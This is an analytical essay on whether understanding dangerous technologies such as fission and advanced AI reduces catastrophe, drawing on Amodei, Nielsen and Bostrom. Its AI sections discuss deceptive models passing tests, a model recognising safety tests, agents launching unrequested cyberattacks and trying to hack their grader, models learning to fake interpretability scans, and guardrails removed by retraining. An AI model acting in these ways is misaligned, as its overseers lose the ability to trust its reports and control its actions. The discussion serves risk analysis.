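# Whether Understanding a Dangerous Technology Better Makes Catastrophe Less Likely

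## What counts as understanding, and how it can change risk

A few technologies can kill very large numbers of people, through failure or deliberate use. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the usual examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and engineers have mostly responded to such dangers by studying the technology more closely, assuming that people handle a technology better when they understand it better. Critics reply that deep knowledge mainly gives people more power, or that the remaining danger comes from rivalry between states and companies, which technical knowledge does not fix. Judging between these views is hard partly because "understanding" and "risk" each have several meanings.

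The same physics explains both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a reactor running at steady power, each split leads on average to exactly one more. Operators can keep it steady because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late, so the reaction changes slowly enough to control. A bomb designer arranges the material so that the neutrons that emerge immediately are enough to multiply the reaction, which then grows too fast to control.

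The people who first worked on fission saw from the start that it could be used for both power and bombs. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, notes that the US government's Uranium Committee named both uses in a report of November 1939. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, expected the chain reaction to stay under control in suitable conditions and to "proceed with explosive violence" in others. His list of military applications included both submarine engines and bombs. That July Britain's M.A.U.D. Committee (1941) wrote two reports, one on uranium for a bomb and the other on uranium as a source of power. After the war five consultants to the US State Department looked for a way to permit atomic power and prevent atomic bombs. They concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*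 (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that the two lines of development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

### How it works, how it fails, what people could make it do

Technical understanding here means knowledge of how a technology works, how it fails and what people could make it do. It does not include the rules for using the technology, such as treaties and licences.

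People can gain some of these kinds of knowledge before others. Compton could already list what fission might do, and he judged that bombs could hardly be ready before 1945, the year the first ones were exploded. But nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and he put the chance of getting one from ordinary uranium at only somewhat better than even. There was also no experience of how reactors fail, because nobody had run one.

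Different kinds of knowledge can also spread separately. The committee that passed Barnard and colleagues' report to the Secretary of State distinguished between basic science, industrial know-how and knowledge of how to construct the bomb. It estimated that publishing the limited information diplomats needed for their first discussions might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would need to build its own weapon.

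With AI, the gap between these kinds of knowledge is unusually wide. Developers train a modern AI model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they can know every step of the training without knowing what the resulting model will do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, uses "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up. Researchers therefore study finished models almost as a biologist studies an organism. Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside and why it produces its outputs. In red-teaming, people search deliberately for inputs that make a model misbehave. Evaluations are systematic tests of, among other things, what a model can do.

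Different kinds of understanding affect risk in different ways. Knowing how a technology fails lets engineers repair a design, while knowing what it could do may warn a government but may also give an attacker ideas. Sometimes the same knowledge can be used to make a product safer or to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes researchers who took an AI system that used chemists' knowledge of toxicity to design non-toxic drugs, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

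### Accident, misuse and rivalry

Accident risk is the chance of unintended harm, and misuse risk is the chance of intentional harm. Much of the accident risk from AI concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system may be competent and still do damage because it pursues the wrong aims.

Intention does not cleanly separate accidents from misuse. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent disasters between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. If "accident" means only that nobody wanted the harm, the term includes negligence and leaves open whether anyone is to blame. That definition is more useful here because engineers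 can learn from negligent failures as well as innocent ones.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that classifying AI risks as accidents or misuse captures only the last step in a chain of causes, and they proposed a "structural" perspective that includes the earlier pressures. One of their examples is the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Better engineering might have helped, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

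Zwetsloot and Dafoe's category is broad enough to include the railways of 1914. On one disputed account, their interlocking timetables pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as planned. The most relevant part of the category here is the risk from rivalry, where a developer or state that takes care falls behind one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate category, the "AI race", alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control.

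Barnard and colleagues had faced the same problem in 1946, national rivalry, which they called "the heart of the difficulty". They held that no technical skill could make inspection safe if each nation kept its own dangerous plants. Critics often say the same about knowledge in general. But Barnard and colleagues also credited patient study of the technical facts for their eventual plan, in which an international authority would run the dangerous activities itself. The decisive fact was that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so a body that controlled uranium would control the problem. Governments never adopted the plan, but technical knowledge had at least made clear what an agreement would need to cover.

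### Counting disasters

In the simplest model, the expected number of disasters in a year is p × n, where p is the chance of disaster each time someone uses a technology and n is the number of uses that year.

Suppose a technology fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses and people use it 1,000 times a year. On average, that causes one disaster every ten years. Researchers then learn how it fails and cut the failure rate tenfold, to one in 100,000. The technology now looks safe enough for wider use, and use grows twentyfold, to 20,000 times a year. Disasters then happen once every five years on average, twice as often as before, even though each use is ten times safer. In general, harm falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows.

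Whether the research did damage depends on why use grew. If use would have grown twentyfold anyway, the old failure rate would have caused two disasters a year, and the research prevented nine in ten of them. People sometimes take more risk because an activity has become safer, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation, but use also grows because a product gets cheaper or a population gets richer.

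Driving in the United States became much safer per mile between 1921 and 1972, but total deaths rose because people drove more. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 13,253 road deaths in 1921, or 24.08 per 100 million vehicle-miles. By 1972 the rate had fallen to 4.41, but Americans drove about 23 times as far, and deaths reached 55,600. At the 1921 rate, the traffic of 1972 would have killed about 303,000 people, though people probably would not have driven so much on roads that deadly. After 1972 the rate fell faster than mileage grew. By 2024 mileage had grown about 2.6-fold, the rate had fallen to 1.19, and deaths were down to 39,254. The table doesn't give causes, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from understanding and how much from law, medicine or habit.

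The product leaves out how bad each disaster is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and a fuller calculation would also multiply by severity. A better-understood technology is often more powerful, so severity can change too.

For misuse, it is more natural to count people than uses, so n is the number of people who could carry out an attack, and p is the chance in a year that any one of them tries and succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. On that basis, if AI assistants multiplied the group a hundredfold, the risk would rise a hundredfold. This assumes that newcomers would be as likely to try, and to succeed, as trained biologists, which nobody has established.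 There is less doubt that the risk would increase. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

Rivalry can affect both numbers, since competitors in a hurry may skip precautions and also put a product into use sooner. At Uber, p rose even though nobody had lost any knowledge.

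### Disasters that can happen only once

People can study a fatal car crash afterward, but some disasters would leave nobody alive to study them. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished between endurable disasters, from which people can recover, and terminal ones. He used the term existential risk for threats that are both global and terminal, meaning they would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for events that kill millions of people or do comparable damage, most of which humanity would survive.

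When one failure ends the series, no later improvement can make up for it. The expected number of disasters no longer means much, because there can be at most one. The useful measure is the chance of getting through every use without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n for n uses that each have a failure chance of p. If a failure of the invented technology were terminal, a failure chance of one in 10,000 per use and 10,000 uses over ten years would give about a 37 per cent chance of survival. A failure chance of one in 100,000 and 200,000 uses over the same period would give about 14 per cent.

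People learn how cars and boilers fail from actual failures, and each failure can make the next less likely. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". The probability of disaster has to be low before the first one happens, so the knowledge must come from theory, small-scale tests or milder events of the same type. Bostrom's example of a milder event is a small meteor impact, which helps scientists estimate the odds of a large one.

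Better theory can sometimes remove a risk without any change to the technology. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people must decide based on what they know. Two governments then used the same body of knowledge to build their arsenals, which Bostrom considers a much greater danger.

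This is why superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is especially important to the argument. Bostrom imagined asking such a system to solve a mathematical problem, and the system turning the solar system into a calculating device to do it, killing the person who asked. When weaker AI systems misbehave, people survive and researchers learn from what happened. The argument depends on whether those lessons would still hold for a system far more capable than any the researchers had studied.

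Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its irreversible "one-way doors", but adds that new norms and institutions eventually absorbed every earlier technological upheaval. That is some evidence that humans can adapt, but weaker evidence about risks that could end civilisation, since any civilisation able to write its own history has survived so far.

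### What understanding has done and what more of it would do

"Understanding made this technology safer" is a claim about total effect, compared with a world in which people had learned nothing. "More understanding will make it safer" is a claim about marginal return, the reduction in risk from one more unit of research given what people already know. The first can be true while the second is false. The invented technology is an example if we add an earlier stage in which people knew very little, and assume that each round of research caused the growth in use that followed it.

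| Stage | Chance of disaster per use | Uses per year | Expected disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any research | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| After one round | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| After two rounds | 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 |

Research cut disasters by four fifths from the top row to the bottom row, even though the second round doubled them.

The marginal returns to safety research often shrink because researchers tend to find the easy repairs early. They can also grow, if a later finding makes earlier ones usable. In the FHWA figures, the death rate on American roads was 1.11 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2010 and 1.19 in 2024, after a century of steep decline. Returns may have shrunk, or the research may have kept working while something else, such as worse driving, cancelled its gains. Measuring a marginal return requires an estimate of what would have happened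 without the extra research, which is very hard to get for rare disasters.

How much better understanding reduces risk also depends on which danger remains. Another year of work on machine vision would probably not have saved the pedestrian killed in 2018, because the car had already detected her.

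## The view that understanding prevents disasters

The case for more research starts with failures that, unlike the Uber crash, nobody sees coming. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives the example of a clockwork watch that may tick normally a month before it breaks. Listening to it wouldn't reveal the problem, but someone who opened the case might find the weak part. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wants researchers to look inside AI models in the same way.

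### How knowledge could lower the risk

Understanding how a technology works lets people predict a failure and prevent it. Prediction is most useful where nobody can run a realistic test. For instance, no company can test an AI model by giving it real control of a country's power grid. Amodei argues that someone who understood the model's workings could in principle deduce what it would do.

Understanding a technology also helps designers know how large their safety margin is. Suppose tests show that a type of cable breaks at loads between 9 and 11 tonnes. A builder who never loads it beyond 3 tonnes has a threefold margin even on the weakest cable. If the builder knows only that such cables break somewhere between 2 and 20 tonnes, the same limit may leave no margin. AI developers are closer to the second case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei writes that many financial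 and safety-critical businesses do not use AI because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm.

Once a system is in use, people who know the signs of trouble can watch for them. Amodei wants AI companies to monitor their models inside the company and among customers, and to publish the problems they find. Other companies can then look for the same problems in their own models before they have similar failures.

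Technical knowledge also helps people check each other's promises, because they have to know what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He hoped that rival developers would use the score in shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes the proposal as a promise by each company not to cross certain limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but saw drawbacks in using the score to set limits. The score does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could presumably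 make a model more capable without changing its score.

Anthropic has proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But a company that reports on itself can leave things out, as Amodei admits of Anthropic's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). To address this, he proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

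Finally, people who doubt that a technology is dangerous may change their minds when someone shows them the danger. This kind of persuasion is a large part of Amodei's argument about AI.

### Amodei's argument from opacity

Amodei compares training an AI model to growing a plant, because developers don't design what goes on inside the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he attributes many of AI's risks to developers not being able to see how their models work.

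Deception is the hardest case because a deceptive model would try to look honest when developers question it or watch what it does. Amodei likens relying on these checks to trying to identify terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that honest and deceptive models alike pass a behavioural test 95 per cent of the time. A model that passes still has a one in ten chance of being deceptive, so the developer has learned nothing from the test. Now suppose researchers can also scan the model's insides, and the scan flags 80 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. A clean scan would cut the chance of deception to about 2 per cent, and a flag would raise it to 64 per cent. An imperfect scan can therefore be useful, provided it detects something the model cannot easily fake.

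There was already some sign of faking by January 2026, when Amodei wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests.

Opacity also makes it harder to agree about the risk. In April 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence that models deceived people or sought power outside somewhat artificial experiments. Nobody could look inside a model and see thoughts of deception or power-seeking, so the debate relied on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both sides. He doubted that companies would slow down for safety with so much money at stake, though he thought it just barely possible if truly compelling evidence appeared. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

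He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. It might also help prevent misuse. Users can sometimes trick a model into giving dangerous help, and developers discover each trick only by trying it. If developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

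Developers would use the scan as doctors do, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. Amodei says developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results. A model rewarded for clean scans may learn to produce them, and the scan would then stop being an independent check. Even consulting the scan too often while adjusting the training would slowly weaken it as a check.

Amodei wanted all this before very powerful AI arrived, because such systems would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy. He thought it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He thought partial progress would help too, since each advance would let researchers find more of a model's problems.

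Seventeen months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of more AI, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In another essay, he cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as an example of evidence that had made AI's risks "undeniable". Both knowledge of what models can do and an actual failure had clearly helped to persuade him. He had expected the evidence to come from looking inside models, but none of this did.

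### Why AI companies say they must build the strongest models

Researchers can look inside a model only after somebody has built it. Anthropic gave this as part of its reason for existing in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that people who only theorise can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do, so safety research needs experiments on "frontier" models, the most capable of their day.

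Anthropic gave four reasons for that last step. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written statement of values. Researchers need to learn how their methods and a model's properties change as models grow, because the models they most want to make safe do not exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from those models.

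Anthropic did not claim to know whether alignment would be easy, hard but solvable, or practically impossible. If it was practically impossible, the company's job would be to prove that safety methods fail and to raise the alarm. But Anthropic warned that this worst case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. Experiments could then keep giving reassuring results until it was too late, which is a serious weakness in a plan that relies on them.

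The four reasons support access to strong models, which doesn't require building them, let alone being ahead of other developers. According to *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic has let selected outside researchers study Claude since 2022, before it went on sale. Anthropic's case for also building models is that a safety-minded organisation needs to know how to put research quickly into real systems. That doesn't require a lead either. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it at first for safety research, and began to deploy it after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

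The argument for being ahead is mainly about influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that a leading company has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Despite this acceleration, he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and he rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

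Work at the frontier of AI gains time only if it brings the necessary safety knowledge forward by more months than it brings dangerous AI forward. Both numbers are hard to estimate because they depend on what rival companies would have done otherwise.

Amodei argues in his September essay that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. This supports Anthropic's claim that researchers need strong models, but it also means that the most useful knowledge becomes available shortly before the models become dangerous. Researchers a few years from now may also conclude that today's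 models were too weak to teach them much about alignment.

### Ignorance, willingness and time

More knowledge prevents a disaster only if ignorance would have caused it. The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the attack. In one sense, then, ignorance was to blame. But closer supervision might have caught the problem without any advance in the science of AI. Thezvi reports that the episode made people worry about OpenAI's supervision and safety culture.

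Amodei's own plans allow for failures of this kind. Ball lists four areas in which Amodei wants to use the time a slowdown would provide: alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence". The last includes monitoring models and confining them to sealed test environments, and much of it is careful management.

To prevent a disaster, people who know about the danger must also be able and willing to act. *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that interpretability will reliably show that models are scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims, and that nobody will have a good way to deal with it. That finding would at least give developers a reason to withhold the model, but they would have to be willing to give up the benefits of releasing it.

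Critics doubt that they would. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced a protest against the company that November. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

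Anthropic can answer that it has made some sacrifices, but the concrete ones are small so far. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and a first small step. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement is six more generations of Claude away, which he considers optimistic, and the waits would then total 84 days.

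The knowledge also has to arrive in time, and Amodei's forecasts of April 2025 suggested that it might not. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan of AI models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. The scan might come sooner, since Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems by 2027. Amodei also hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to make AI safer. If such AI came by 2027 and the scan took even five years, that lead would be too short.

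Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the safety researchers. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, and so favours a pause and an international agreement. This is still a case for understanding, because the added years are for research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that in some realistic scenarios, alignment researchers will not have enough time unless somebody restrains development.

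### Safety without a full theory

People have often made dangerous things safer without fully understanding them. Engineers improved steam boilers partly by trial and error, and the British navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C. Amodei notes that people sometimes control systems they understand only in principle, such as economies. Similarly, Anthropic uses Constitutional AI to train Claude to have good values without knowing in detail how the model represents them. If that works, a full theory of the model may be unnecessary.

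The usual reply is that a method found by trial and error may fail when conditions change, as the navy found. In the 1860s it switched from lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. Nobody knew what the active ingredient was, so they couldn't tell from the recipe that the new juice was worse. Amodei has a similar worry about Claude. He is fairly optimistic that its training will work in new situations, but he says nobody can be sure, and he wants a separate check that looks inside the model. Deception may also be harder to notice than scurvy, because a deceptive model might show no symptoms until it was powerful enough to do great damage.

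This is a good argument for knowing more than experience alone can teach, but it does not show that developers need a complete theory. They also need experience. A watchmaker who opens a watch recognises the weak part largely because other watches have broken, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system fail.

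## The view that deep understanding adds power for harm as well as good

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that humanity would still be in great danger even if developers understood AI well enough to make a superintelligent system do what its users wanted. He also argues that the researchers who made the system obedient might have brought the danger closer. Nielsen is a physicist who wrote a book about neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. He took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined any further involvement.

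In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) finds it plausible that a superintelligence could escape human control, but he treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which somebody or something gains far more destructive power than anyone has now. He imagines an entirely obedient system working for Vladimir Putin, or for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked people with sarin nerve gas in the 1990s.

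### Why useful knowledge is also dangerous

Someone who learns how a virus gets past the immune system has learned a fact about biology. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen calls such understanding "value-free", because it becomes good or bad only when people use it.

People usually want to understand a system so that they can control it. Doctors already use altered viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, for example to treat spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. To improve such treatments, researchers have to learn what governs a virus's spread and its side effects. Nielsen compares this control to a dial, because someone who can turn it one way to help patients can often turn it the other way to hurt people. He concludes that any deep enough understanding of reality is dual use.

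Nielsen's main historical example is quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms, which physicists worked out mostly in the 1920s. It explains why some solids conduct electricity and others don't, and why a trace of impurity changes how well silicon conducts. Engineers used that knowledge to make transistors and then computer chips. The theory also contributed much to molecular biology. But nuclear weapons depended on quantum mechanics too, and Nielsen finds it hard to see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

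The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He had worked on the atomic bomb, and he worried about nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

Quantum mechanics is good evidence that one theory can lead to both helpful and harmful uses, but weaker evidence that people must accept both. A nuclear bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and a computer chip needs neither. Governments have therefore been able to guard bomb materials while companies sold chips to almost everyone. Nielsen himself says the limited supply of these materials has probably kept amateurs from building bombs. So even when nobody can separate the safe parts of a theory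 from the dangerous ones, people can sometimes control something that only the dangerous use requires.

Nielsen expects superintelligence to weaken such barriers, especially the need for expertise. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some trained as scientists, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its leaders wanted to bring about an apocalypse, but their attacks killed only dozens of people. A superintelligent adviser could give a similar group the competence that Aum lacked.

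AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen thinks these guardrails won't last. People disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies are unlikely to accept the limits that suit a consumer product. Others can remove the guardrails. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. That evidence concerns models anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop strangers from retraining it, though it can't stop a rival or a government from building another.

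### Market-supplied safety

Many people who fear a rogue AI have gone to work on alignment. Nielsen accepts that they are reducing some risks, but he thinks they may be making the overall danger worse because of why companies pay for the work.

Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", safety companies provide because it is good for business. Market incentives work well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see where it came from. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, and he takes Boeing's billion-dollar losses over the 737 MAX as a sign that the incentives are working. The incentives work badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers.

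In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen says this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better ways of training models to behave, including Constitutional AI. Well-behaved models please customers, journalists and governments, so the companies grow and can build stronger models. He concludes that alignment work brings dangerous capabilities sooner and does little about what people will do with them. He believes that alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have, in many cases, raised the chance of human extinction or something about as bad, though he calls this a very strong statement and desperately hopes he is wrong. Safety researchers disagree about how much one of the training methods, which uses human feedback, sped up the race to build stronger models.

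Nielsen thinks alignment has some value. He compares it to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who only lifts weights will eventually swim worse. He argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so one more person can usually do more good by working on institutions and defences outside those companies.

By Nielsen's own test, though, the market is likely to neglect part of alignment. A model that hid its real aims for years would, like asbestos, do customers no visible harm in that time. Companies have more reason to make their models polite than to pay for research that might show a profitable model is untrustworthy. Anthropic does pay for some of this research, and Nielsen believes nearly all technical alignment work also serves business goals, but he gives no figures for how much of the harder research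 gets done. If little is done, one more researcher could still make a large difference.

### Safe matches

Nielsen compares making a powerful AI system safe to making matches "safe". Societies protect themselves from fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, through less flammable materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades. Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses. Nielsen argues that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, and that changing the surroundings is slow, expensive and poorly rewarded by the market.

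Safety matches light only on a specially prepared surface, which makes accidental fires less likely but hardly hinders an arsonist. Similarly, alignment could prevent many accidents and still leave the world exposed to people who build or retrain a system for harm. Unlike a match, though, an AI model can refuse a harmful request and might even help to catch the person who made it.

The comparison also doesn't settle how bad the harm would be. Fire kills people every year, and civilisation carries on. Nielsen's worst fears can come true only if there are inventions far more destructive than fire that people could find and would struggle to defend against.

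### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

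Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose it had then turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. The government might have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why and some would have worked it out. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed even in the optimistic version of this story.

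Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets a lower bar for devastation than for existential risk, defining it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

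The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch people closely enough to make even the most widely condemned crimes virtually impossible. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People have many different motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

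He describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals so exposed that whoever strikes first survives |
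| Type-2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| Type-0 | People use a technology in good faith and a hidden danger devastates civilisation | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

More technical understanding would help most with hidden dangers, since a better calculation might reveal them in time. It would help much less when the danger comes from a technology working as its users intend. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, for example, the knowledge of how to make them would itself make the world vulnerable.

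People might understand a risk fairly well and take it anyway. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had estimated a 1 per cent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that settling the question would take ten more years of study. He thinks they might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Germany would get one first. He sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence.

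If mass destruction becomes easy, it will be especially hard to prevent by changing people's minds. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. Suppose the number is between one and 8,000, and is as likely to be between one and ten as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the group to 4,000 would then prevent disaster only if more than 4,000 people were needed, and the chance of that is about 8 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

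Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world in general. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device around the neck that sent video and sound for computers to check, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. He doesn't say that governments should build this, and he recognises that it could help a despotic regime stay in power. He regards the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

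### A matter of degree

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses a narrower version of the hypothesis. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and easy to follow, whereas Bostrom's black ball may be expensive and difficult to make. Nielsen imagines a planet to show how ignorance could be the only protection against such a recipe. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them can light the sand, and the fire spreads across the planet because magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example helps readers imagine how a civilisation could be in danger without suspecting it.

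Later, Nielsen argued that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He writes that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly allows smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. Vulnerability also depends on the conditions around a technology. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

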